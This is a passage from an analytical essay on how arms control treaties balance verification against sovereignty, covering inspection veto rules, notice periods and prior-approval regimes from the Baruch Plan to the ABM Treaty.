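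Russia based the closed strip on the treaty's own wording, which requires aircraft to stay ten kilometres from the border of a state outside the treaty. It had recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent in 2008, and argued that they were such states. Hardly any other government agreed, but Russia could block any ruling against it because the treaty's commission in Vienna decides by consensus. A host with no right to refuse a flight can still refuse part of one, and the observing state can only complain, retaliate or leave the treaty.

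Russia announced in January 2021 that it would follow the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty, and left that December. It said the American exit had upset the treaty's balance and that the remaining members had not guaranteed to withhold their images of Russia from the United States. Russia could no longer photograph the United States under the treaty, although the remaining NATO members could still photograph Russia.

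In their public complaints, neither Washington nor Moscow objected to having given up control of its airspace. Washington complained that Russia was cheating and gathering information on targets, and Moscow complained that information would now flow only one way. Governments do not always state their real motives, so these may not have been their actual reasons.

### Counting warheads under New START

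Under New START, American and Russian officers inspected each other's nuclear bases to check the declarations in the treaty's database. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed ones. As with Open Skies, inspections required neither a vote nor an accusation against the host.

The inspection team gave 32 hours' notice of its arrival and named the base only once it was in the country. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose section but could cover each warhead. The inspectors could count the covered shapes and check the number against the declaration without seeing what a warhead looked like.

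The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020. The treaty gave the host one way to refuse an inspection, by temporarily exempting facilities in exceptional circumstances. Russia used this clause in August 2022 to block a restart, arguing that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

### Who can stop an inspection

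Treaties with many members have to settle who decides when one member suspects another of cheating. Two of them give nearly opposite answers.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory by staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Preparations begin as soon as the paperwork is in order. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

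The Council has 41 members, as a 2024 memo from the Washington think tank FDD notes, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats, 39 members remain, and nine abstentions are enough to let the inspection go ahead.

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions instead puts the burden on the state requesting an inspection. A member that suspects a secret test must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on lawfully gathered technical intelligence. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) gives the Executive Council 96 hours to decide and requires at least 30 of its 51 members to vote for the inspection. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. A suspected state therefore avoids inspection if 22 members withhold their support,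 or 20 if it and its accuser both sit on the Council.

So if no member of either Council votes, the chemical inspection goes ahead and the nuclear inspection does not.

Once a test-ban inspection is under way, however, the host can't halt it unless a majority of all Council members votes to do so. The team must send a progress report within 25 days, and the Council then has 72 hours to vote to stop the inspection. The team needs majority approval to drill for radioactive debris, and separate majority approval to stay beyond 60 days, for up to 70 more. If the team recommends ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the Council objects.

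Test-ban inspections may face a higher bar at the start because they burden the host more. They can cover 1,000 square kilometres and last for months, whereas a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

| Measure | What starts a visit | Who can stop it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies flight | 72 hours' notice, within a quota | The host, if the flight breaks the treaty's rules | More than 1,500 |
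| New START inspection | 32 hours' notice, up to 18 a year | The host, by a temporary exemption | 328 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | A request by any party | 31 of 41 Council members, within 12 hours | None known |
| Test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 Council votes, within 96 hours | 22 members who withhold their votes | None, as the treaty is not in force |

No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW still prepares for one, and the agenda in OPCW (2025) includes a report to the Council on the staff's readiness. Inspections under the test-ban treaty cannot begin until all 44 listed states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The organisation setting up the treaty's verification system has only rehearsed inspections, most elaborately in Jordan in 2014.

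Challenge inspections have not become common, even under a rule that makes them hard to stop. A state that requests one, unlike a state making a routine visit under a quota, publicly accuses another of breaking the law, and the inspection may find nothing. The accuser must also hand over the information behind its suspicion, which can reveal how it spies. Other states' power to send inspectors is real, but a state weighing whether to join has no past case to show how a government behaves when a challenge team arrives at a site it would rather keep closed.

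### Managed access

A chemical plant or weapons laboratory under suspicion may contain secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as a commercial process or the design of a lawful weapon. Managed access is a set of rules that lets the host shield these secrets during an inspection.

The inspected state must let the chemical inspectors into the requested site, but only to establish facts relevant to the suspicion. It may protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential data, and the convention's verification annex lists ways to do so. The state can remove papers from an office, cover equipment and displays, or log off computers. It can also limit sample tests to the presence or absence of particular chemicals, or let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening every one.

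A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. For example, it might open a shrouded tank just far enough to confirm that the tank contains fuel. The inspectors report how much access and cooperation they received, so a government that shields too much remains under suspicion.

The test ban has similar rules. Under the text published by the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, the host may take measures it considers necessary to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods. The host sees a draft of their report, has 48 hours to comment, and can ask them not to circulate unrelated information. Both treaties also let the host refuse an observer from the accusing state, although the inspectors' report will include the refusal.

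Such rules limit what the visitors learn. They do nothing to restore the host's power to keep them out.

### When transparency exposes a state to attack

Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see guards, roads, ventilation shafts and whatever else is on the site. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this exposure is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to assure one side that the other is not cheating would also reveal too much for the inspected side to remain safe.

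They set this out in a model with two states. One may try to arm in secret, and the other watches. A deal without inspections deters cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the incentive to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state can expect W from a conflict, compared with V if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is what a cheating state stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both countries an arms race or a war. The cheating state loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails but the watcher detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below one, discounts the future.

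If τ is too low, a state gains by cheating. Satellites and spies may raise τ enough for the two states to make a deal without inspections. If they cannot, the state that might arm has to let the other side inspect it. The condition then keeps the same form, but τ is higher, and V and S are adjusted because the inspecting state may use what it learns to attack.

That adjustment adds a second condition. As τ rises, so does the watcher's expected gain from a war. If that gain plus what the host could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly exceeds everything the two have to share, no bargain can satisfy both. This condition sets a maximum level of inspection, while the first sets a minimum. For example, cheating might pay unless inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of catching it, while any scheme with a better than 50 per cent chance would show the watcher where to strike. No scheme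 could then work, even though both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race.

The gap between floor and ceiling depends on what the treaty limits and what is near it. Battleships are large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian ships, and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited them without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed close inspection. Britain resisted such inspection, partly because inspectors would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technologies have both civilian and military uses, so the difficulty extends to many others. It would also arise for inspectors in a data centre that served both uses.

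Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, which had also been in charge of hiding weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

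The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles went better, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. It later proposed opening only one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had come to think that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces.

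These cases make it plausible that fear of exposure has blocked agreements, but they are weaker evidence that it is the main obstacle everywhere. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much inspections could have reduced the spending. Soviet records are also thinner than American ones, so it is harder to know what Soviet leaders feared.

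### Security costs and sovereignty costs

Coe and Vaynman describe a security cost, which arises when a state becomes easier to attack or outcompete because of what others have learned about it. Their model leaves out sovereignty costs, which a state can bear even if the visitors learn nothing useful, for example because its government resents foreign officers on its bases or fears the precedent. They predict that the two states will always reach a deal if openness does no military harm, however tempting it is to cheat.

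Changing the rules of an inspection can affect the host's control over access without affecting what inspectors learn, or vice versa. Whether 30 votes are needed to start a visit or 31 to stop it affects how much say the host has over the visit, but the inspectors will see the same site with the same instruments either way. Covering warheads and capping camera resolution limit what visitors learn, but the host must still admit them. An Open Skies flight combines a heavy duty with modest exposure. The host may not put any of its territory off limits, but the pictures are less detailed than commercially available images.

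A government's concerns about authority and secrecy overlap, because the power to turn inspectors away also protects its secrets. Managed access offers a rough way to tell the two concerns apart. If a government drops its objection once the inspectors agree to covers, sensors or a shorter list of buildings, it was probably worried about security. If it still refuses, it may object to the loss of authority or it may be cheating, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

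A third party can reduce the security risk by sending its own inspectors and reporting only whether the state has complied. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties rely on this. It works only as long as the host trusts the inspectors to keep what they see confidential. After the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq, a government with powerful enemies has reason to doubt that they will.

Putin's speech suspending New START in February 2023 mainly described a security risk. Two months earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck a base for Russia's long-range bombers. He said that Western specialists had helped to equip the drones, and asked why Russia should now show its nuclear sites to their governments. Russia had accepted the loss of sovereignty for years, letting American inspectors onto its missile bases many times. The inspectors' authority under the treaty had not changed since 2011,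 but Russia now had much more reason to fear what they might pass on.

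## Notice with a waiting period or a condition

An agreement that requires a day's notice of a missile test barely delays the test. Other agreements make a state wait months after giving notice, or forbid an act unless the state announced it by a certain date. Nobody else can veto the act under these rules, so the state still decides. But a government that changes its plans late may have to wait months or even years before it can lawfully carry them out.

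### Four months before the keel

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), better known as the Second London Naval Treaty, limited the size and guns of new warships. The United States, France, Britain and most of Britain's dominions signed it. Japan had walked out of the conference two months earlier, and Italy refused to sign.

Early each year, every party had to send the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each class and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. Before laying a ship's keel, it also had to send that ship's particulars, including displacement, dimensions, speed, fuel, guns and torpedo tubes. The recipients had to keep all this confidential until the builder published it. The builder could not lay the keel until every other party had held both the programme and the particulars for four months.

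Suppose a navy had already declared its programme and the particulars of a new battleship reached the last recipient on 1 March. The shipyard had to wait four months, which the treaty counted as 30 days each, so it could not start building until the end of June. If the admirals decided in mid-June to fit heavier guns, they had to report the change and wait another four months, until mid-October, which made it hard to build a different ship from the one declared.

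The other governments could use the time to study the design, complain about it or plan a ship to match it. They could not extend the wait or stop a ship that stayed within the treaty's limits, because no article provided for an objection or a vote.

The parties could not always respond quickly to each other's plans either. A party could start building only ships listed in its programme, and could depart from that programme mid-year only if new circumstances affected its security. Under the treaty, another party's lawful shipbuilding did not count as such a circumstance. If Britain announced five extra battleships after the United States had sent out its own programme, the United States would normally have had to wait until the next year's programme to respond.

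The treaty allowed several exceptions for emergencies. A navy that lost a ship by accident could replace it as soon as the others had received the new ship's particulars. A party at war could suspend any of its obligations. If an outside power built a ship above the limits, a party could give notice that it meant to exceed them too, and could do so after three months of consultation even if the others disagreed.

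The parties used this last exit in 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building oversized battleships. In June they raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

Three naval powers accepted a binding wait on their most important weapons. But they were unlikely to fight one another, and a four-month delay mattered little when a battleship took years to build. Governments were more careful when a rival was involved. When the Soviet Union agreed to a similar exchange with Britain in 1937, it kept the right to withhold information on its Far Eastern fleet, which faced Japan.

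### When late notice becomes a ban

Troop exercises are harder to regulate than battleships because an army can assemble in days, and an exercise can hide preparations for an attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The OSCE (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) explains that inviting observers was optional.

Eleven years later, 35 states agreed on much stricter rules in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) of the CSCE, the East–West conference that later became the OSCE. They promised 42 days' written notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if these were organised into a division or at least two brigades. By 15 November each year, they also had to exchange calendars of the exercises they planned for the next year.

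The 57 OSCE members now work under the *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), which kept the 42-day notice period but lowered the threshold to 9,000 troops.

| Document | Notice | Troops that trigger it | Exercises barred unless announced earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 | Over 40,000, unless in the annual calendar; over 75,000, unless also announced a year before that |
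| Vienna, 2011 | 42 days | 9,000 | Over 40,000, unless announced at both of those dates |

The last column contains what the Stockholm negotiators called constraining provisions. These required a state that wanted to hold an exercise with 80,000 troops in June 1990 to tell the others by 15 November 1988. A government that first considered the exercise in January 1989 had missed the deadline and could announce it that November, but only for 1991. The rule barred the 1990 exercise even though no other state had objected, and it did not let the other states waive the deadline.

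When the conference ended, the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* described the rule as requiring at least two years' notice of the largest exercises and one year's notice of those above 40,000 troops. The actual minimum was shorter. A state could announce an exercise of 80,000 troops on 15 November 1988 and begin it on 1 January 1990, less than 14 months later. An exercise of 50,000 could begin less than seven weeks after it appeared in the calendar.

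Such a rule takes away a government's freedom to decide on a large exercise at short notice. The government can still hold an exercise of any size if it plans early enough for its neighbours to ask questions and watch for anything unusual. To use a huge exercise as cover for a surprise attack, it would have to either announce the exercise more than a year ahead or openly break its promise.

The Vienna Document added a cap on large exercises. A state may hold only one exercise above 40,000 troops in any three years, no matter how early it announces a second.

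All these rules are politically binding, so a government that ignores one breaks a public commitment but does not breach a treaty.

### Snap exercises and other ways out

The Stockholm Document exempted an exercise from advance notice if the government ordered it without warning its own troops. The government had to notify other states only when the troops started moving, and did not have to invite observers unless the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The Vienna Document has the same exception. It exists because an army cannot test how fast its units respond to an alarm if it announces the alarm six weeks ahead.

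The exception also undoes much of the protection. On 26 February 2014, Russia ordered a snap exercise that it said involved 150,000 troops. The next day, Russian soldiers seized the parliament building in Crimea. Whether the text allows an unannounced exercise of that size is open to dispute. The exception lifts only the 42-day rule, so the ban could still apply. But the ban covers exercises "subject to prior notification", and a government can claim that a snap exercise is not one of them.

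States can also avoid the duty to notify by dividing an exercise, because the duty applies to troops in a single activity under a single operational command. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes NATO's complaint that Russia routinely split large exercises into smaller regular and snap ones to stay below the thresholds. Russia replied that the snap exercises were genuine tests of readiness. In 2017, Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 troops in their joint exercise Zapad, just under the 13,000 at which states must invite observers. Western governments thought several times as many took part.

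Western armies had also adjusted to the thresholds. West Germany reportedly cut some divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops in 1987, the first year of the Stockholm rules, and held four above the limit instead of seven. This may have been evasion, but the rules were also partly meant to make exercises smaller.

Some of the gaps date from the negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Soviet Union insisted for two years on including naval and air activity around Europe, while Western governments wanted to cover only land forces. Mikhail Gorbachev conceded in January 1986, so an exercise by ships or aircraft alone requires no notice.

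The 2025 Zapad exercise shows how much discretion remains below the thresholds. Belarus almost halved the planned number of troops. A Belarusian defence official quoted in BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025) said that this removed the duty to admit observers, but that Belarus would invite them anyway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad 2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* noted that the exercise might also fall below the notification threshold. Later estimates of its size varied widely. The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* gives President Putin's figure of 100,000 troops and a Lithuanian vice-minister's estimate of 30,000, with some 8,000 in Belarus. If all of Putin's 100,000 had been in one exercise in Europe, the Vienna Document would have prohibited it unless it had been announced in 2023.

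### What remains of the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is still formally in force, but Russia has stopped carrying out much of it. In January 2022, with troops massing near Ukraine, Russia rejected a Latvian request for an inspection and then ended all such visits, citing the pandemic. It has also withheld its yearly data on its armed forces. The Russian foreign ministry nevertheless said in March 2023 that Russia "does not renounce its obligations" (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, 2023).

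Russia blamed others for the breakdown. The Czech Republic had suspended its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine had declined to take part in the data exchange for 2023. Russia also accused 29 states of sending some notices late, and complained that it had learned of a large exercise in France from the press. The United States said it was still sending Russia everything the document required. By February 2023, 50 states had supplied their data for the year.

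The OSCE is supposed to reissue the document at least every five years but has not done so since 2011. Rosa-Hernández attributes this largely to Russia, which after 2014 made any update conditional on NATO ending its build-up of forces. The responsible committee still meets. Delegates, including Russia's, spent part of a March 2026 session making statements about the war in Ukraine, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 1130th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026).

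The rules never gave any state the power to stop an exercise, so they worked only as long as governments cared about being seen to break them, and by early 2022 Russia clearly did not care.

### Notice of a nuclear plant

The IAEA has moved a notice deadline in a way that limits states' sovereignty more but adds no power to refuse. Its inspectors need to know the layout of a nuclear plant to plan how they will track the material inside. Code 3.1, in a technical annex to each state's safeguards agreement, sets when the state must supply this design information.

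The 1976 version of Code 3.1 set the deadline for sending design information at 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. By then the builders might have nearly finished. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, and the IAEA's Board of Governors tightened the rule in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction.

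A state that has accepted the modified code may still start building a plant the day after it reports its decision to build. The Agency cannot forbid the plant, although its founding statute provided for it to approve some designs. But the state now exposes its plan years before the plant opens, when other governments have the most time to press it to stop.

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, after an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Four years later, when the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the Agency it was going back to the 1976 version. Iranian officials argued that their parliament had never ratified the change. The Agency replied that neither side could alter the annex alone.

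The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow. Iran did not start enriching uranium there until about the end of 2011, so its notice was more than a year early under the 180-day rule. But it was at least two years late under the modified code, because Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007.

Iran said it had built Fordow as a backup in case of an attack on its other sites. That would be a security reason for keeping the plant secret, because a half-built plant is easier to bomb than a finished one under a mountain. But a government that planned to enrich uranium for weapons would also have wanted to hide it. Iran agreed to apply the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. Nearly every other state with significant nuclear activities has accepted the code, which suggests that governments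 can tolerate early notice if they do not expect their enemies to act on it.

### Warships near foreign coasts

Under the law of the sea, a coastal state's territory extends up to 12 nautical miles offshore, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage", which lets them cross this belt peacefully and without stopping. Around 40 states put extra conditions on warships. China requires prior approval, while India, South Korea and, since 2012, Vietnam ask only for advance notice.

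The United States accepts none of these conditions. In January 2016, the destroyer *Curtis Wilbur* sailed within 12 miles of Triton Island in the South China Sea without giving notice. China, Taiwan and Vietnam all claim the island, and the Pentagon said it was challenging their demands for permission or notice. The United States takes the same view of its own coast. When five Chinese warships passed close to Alaska's Aleutian Islands in 2015, the Pentagon called the passage lawful.

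Yet the United States readily tells Russia about its missile tests. In 1988, it and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of missile launches. But after Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Soviet waters in the Black Sea that year, both governments declared in 1989 that warships need neither permission nor prior notice to pass through territorial waters.

Opponents of notice start from the claim that passage is a right. If a ship loses that right by failing to give notice, passage depends on a step that the coastal state has prescribed. The coastal state can also use the warning to declare the voyage unwelcome, ask for a different route or question the ship's purpose. A captain who sails on regardless then appears to defy a response that the state would not have given without the notice. Because customary law develops from what states do and accept, years of compliance could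 become evidence that the coastal state was entitled to notice, and perhaps to more than notice.

Coastal states reply that they want notice of voyages for the same reason Russia wants notice of missile tests, which is to avoid mistaking routine activity for a threat. A small navy may have no other way to know what is approaching. Coastal states also have an arguable legal case, because the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not say whether they may require notice. A 1958 conference nearly settled the question. Delegates struck "authorization" from a draft article, but the remaining text, which let coastal states require notice, failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority.

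The American argument is also weaker as a general rule than as a warning about Triton Island. Under the 1936 Montreux Convention, warships passing through the Turkish Straits must give Turkey advance notice, normally of at least eight days. The United States is not a party, but its navy follows the practice. The convention sets out which ships may pass in peacetime and what Turkey may do about them, so giving notice concedes nothing more. Off Triton Island, the states demanding notice claim an authority over the passage that Washington denies. Any notice there could look like an admission that they have it, whereas Russia claims no such authority over a missile test in California.

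### When a notice turns into a request

Small changes to the 1936 naval treaty would have turned its four-month wait into a veto, even if the text never used the word "approval". The wait began when the building state gave the information to the other parties' diplomats in its own capital, so a recipient could not delay a ship by ignoring the message. If the wait had begun only once each recipient agreed that the information was complete, an unfriendly government could have blocked the ship by repeatedly asking for more. A right to extend the wait while consultations continued would have had the same effect.

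A duty to give reasons also makes notice more like prior approval, but to a lesser degree. A navy that wanted to depart from its programme had to explain why, which invited the other states to judge its reasons, although they could not act on their judgement. If they had been able to reject inadequate reasons, the navy would have needed their permission.

How much a waiting period restricts a state depends on the act it delays. A four-month wait matters little for a ship that a navy will use for 26 years. But an army that needs a show of force next week gets no help from a right to hold an exercise the year after next, even though no foreign government has refused it anything.

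## Prior approval and veto

A rule of prior approval bars a state from acting until another party agrees. If that party does not respond, the state still may not act, whereas a waiting period ends even if other governments object. States have given the power to approve or refuse to international bodies, a rival, allies and suppliers. They did not adopt the most ambitious version of this rule, which the United States proposed less than a year after it dropped the first atomic bombs.

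### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 states. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and license all others. Some proposals for licensing AI take the plan as their model.

The Authority would have owned and run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and would have owned what the plant produced. It would also have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, and only it could have done research on atomic explosives. Governments could have obtained licences only for safer work, such as research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power production. Baruch wanted the line between dangerous and safe work to be constantly re-examined, so a state could have lost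 the right to carry out an activity years after joining because of a new discovery.

A French institute that wanted a small research reactor, for example, would have applied to the Authority for a licence. If France had wanted to separate plutonium, the Authority would have done the work itself, possibly in another country, because the plan spread dangerous plants around the world.

Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. Inspectors who found anyone else running a plutonium plant would not have to work out what it was for, because only the Authority could lawfully run one. The idea came from a State Department study that spring. In Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the committee that forwarded the study approved of how the proposed agency would take over only dangerous activities and leave other research as free as possible.

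Baruch added swift penalties for several offences, including running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties, but Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that enforcement had to be fast because a country that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months to make a bomb, while one starting from nothing would need several years. He dismissed objections based on "narrow sovereignty", which he equated with isolation.

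In return, the United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its technical knowledge, but only once the system of control was working. Surveying the world's uranium, by contrast, would be one of the Authority's first tasks.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal. Its main point, which the American ambassador in Moscow quoted in a telegram that month (Smith 1946), was an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's draft gave states three months to destroy their bombs and left each government to punish violations on its own territory. It would have created no authority that could own or license anything.

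The two plans put the steps in opposite order. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before there was a way to check on other countries. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and give up an independent bomb programme while the United States still had bombs.

Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was designed to keep the American monopoly on the bomb. In a speech to the Security Council the following March, Gromyko said that the control body would have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count on, and that it would interfere without limit in its members' economies. Many people then expected atomic power to become a major source of energy, so a hostile majority that licensed reactors might have held back Soviet industry as well as Soviet weapons. According to a later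 Council record published by the United Nations, the Soviet delegation also appealed to the Commission's mandate, since the General Assembly had asked for a ban on atomic weapons along with control, as part of a general reduction in armaments.

The Commission's vote on 30 December 1946 gave some support to the complaint about majorities. Ten members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that the plan would have restricted. The Soviet Union used that veto in June 1948 to block a resolution endorsing the Commission's work.

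In June 1947 the Soviet Union had offered periodic international inspection of mines and atomic plants, while still refusing international ownership and licensing. It was thus more willing to let foreigners inspect its atomic industry than to let them make decisions about it. But it risked little by making an offer that nobody was likely to accept, and Western governments thought the proposed inspections too weak to find a hidden plant.

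It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders would have accepted any plan. The introduction to the University of Maryland's document collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. They already had a bomb programme, which produced its first explosion in August 1949. A different voting rule would have answered Gromyko's objection, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

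### What the Atomic Energy Agency may approve

When governments created an international atomic agency in 1957, they gave it a much smaller power of approval, which applied to help that a state had requested. Under the Statute of the IAEA, a member planning a peaceful nuclear project may ask the Agency to help it obtain material, equipment or services. The Board of Governors considers whether the project is useful, feasible and safe, and decides by a simple majority of those voting. If the Board approves the project, the Agency and the state sign a project agreement.

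Article XII of the Statute gives the Agency two powers of approval. The Agency may examine and approve the design of reactors and other specialised equipment, but only to ensure that they will serve no military purpose, meet health and safety standards and allow effective safeguards. It may also approve the method for reprocessing used fuel. Reprocessing chemically separates out the plutonium and remaining uranium, and the plutonium can then be used in new fuel or in a bomb.

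The Agency may even require a state to deposit with it any plutonium beyond what the state needs. The state keeps considerable control, because it names the research or reactors for which it needs the material, and the Agency must return deposited material promptly when the state asks for it on the same terms.

A government can avoid all these approvals by not asking the Agency for help. The Agency may also apply Article XII when the parties to another nuclear deal ask it to. It then has these rights only to the extent relevant to that deal, under a Statute provision repeated in an IAEA paper on the safeguards system of the 1960s. If a state breaks a project agreement, the Agency can suspend its help and take back what it supplied. The state may leave the Agency, but under the Statute it remains bound by any project agreement it has signed.

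Few governments used the arrangement. Japan made the first request, for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. Most buyers dealt directly with the United States or another supplier, so the Agency had few projects to exercise its powers over.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly extended the Agency's reach but reduced its authority. States without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. But the treaty provides for these safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verification", as quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. The Agency was to check that states kept their promise not to make bombs, not to judge whether their reactors were a good idea.

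The standard safeguards agreement that followed replaced approval of designs with examination. In the text on the Federation of American Scientists site, the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs about a plant. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, it can require inspectors to study the drawings on the state's premises. A state that takes material out of safeguards to fuel, say, a submarine reactor must agree on the timing and reporting with the Agency, but the Agency's agreement does not include approval of the military activity.

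West Germany and Japan, among others, had worried that inspections would expose their nuclear industries to commercial spying while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states went uninspected. They accepted far broader inspection once it no longer came with a power to refuse approval. The 1992 tightening of Code 3.1 made states report a plant when they decide to build it, but did not restore that power.

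### Keeping a former chemical weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to destroy the plants in which they made chemical weapons. In exceptional cases, a state may turn one into a civilian factory instead, but it must show a compelling need and get permission. The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the Conference of all member states decides whether to approve the request and on what conditions. If there is no consensus, approval requires a two-thirds majority of the members voting.

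The converted plant must be no easier to return to weapons production than any other chemical factory. Inspectors may enter it at any time for ten years after the OPCW's Director-General certifies the conversion.

States have used this procedure regularly. Members declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23, many of them in Russia. Libya joined in 2004, after the deadline for conversions had passed, and wanted to turn its plant at Rabta into a medicine factory. The other members changed the rules to let late joiners apply, and approved the plan.

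An international majority can veto the request, but a refusal can hardly do the applicant serious harm. The state is asking for an exception to a ban and gains an asset if the Conference approves. If the Conference refuses, the state loses a factory that it had already agreed to give up.

### A rival's consent under the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side could deploy up to 100 interceptors around its capital and up to 100 around a field of its own missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

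The negotiators knew that later inventions, such as lasers, might replace the interceptors and radars of 1972, so they added Agreed Statement D (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). If systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, "specific limitations" on them would be subject to discussion and agreement between the two countries.

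The statement literally makes the limitations a matter for agreement, but a new system was not free of limits in the meantime. The statement's opening words tie it to the duty not to deploy any defence except as the treaty allows, and the treaty made no provision for lasers. A country that invented a laser defence therefore could not deploy it until the other side agreed to amend the treaty, and the other side could prevent deployment by doing nothing.

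Under the 1974 protocol, a country only had to notify the other to move its one permitted site from its capital to a missile field, or the other way round. It could do this once, and only in certain years. The two governments could predict how such a move would affect their security, but they kept a veto over weapons that nobody had yet invented, whose effects they could not predict.

Each state received the same veto over the other, along with some assurance that its missiles could still get through in a war, which gave it less reason to build more of them. Both had joined the treaty freely, and either could leave on six months' notice under the usual clause allowing withdrawal if a state decides its supreme interests are in jeopardy.

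### The quarrel over testing

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that included weapons in space. The programme raised the question of when, from research to deployment, the United States needed Soviet consent. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts and barred only their deployment. A chronology from the Federation of American Scientists calls this the "broad" interpretation and the older view the "narrow" one.

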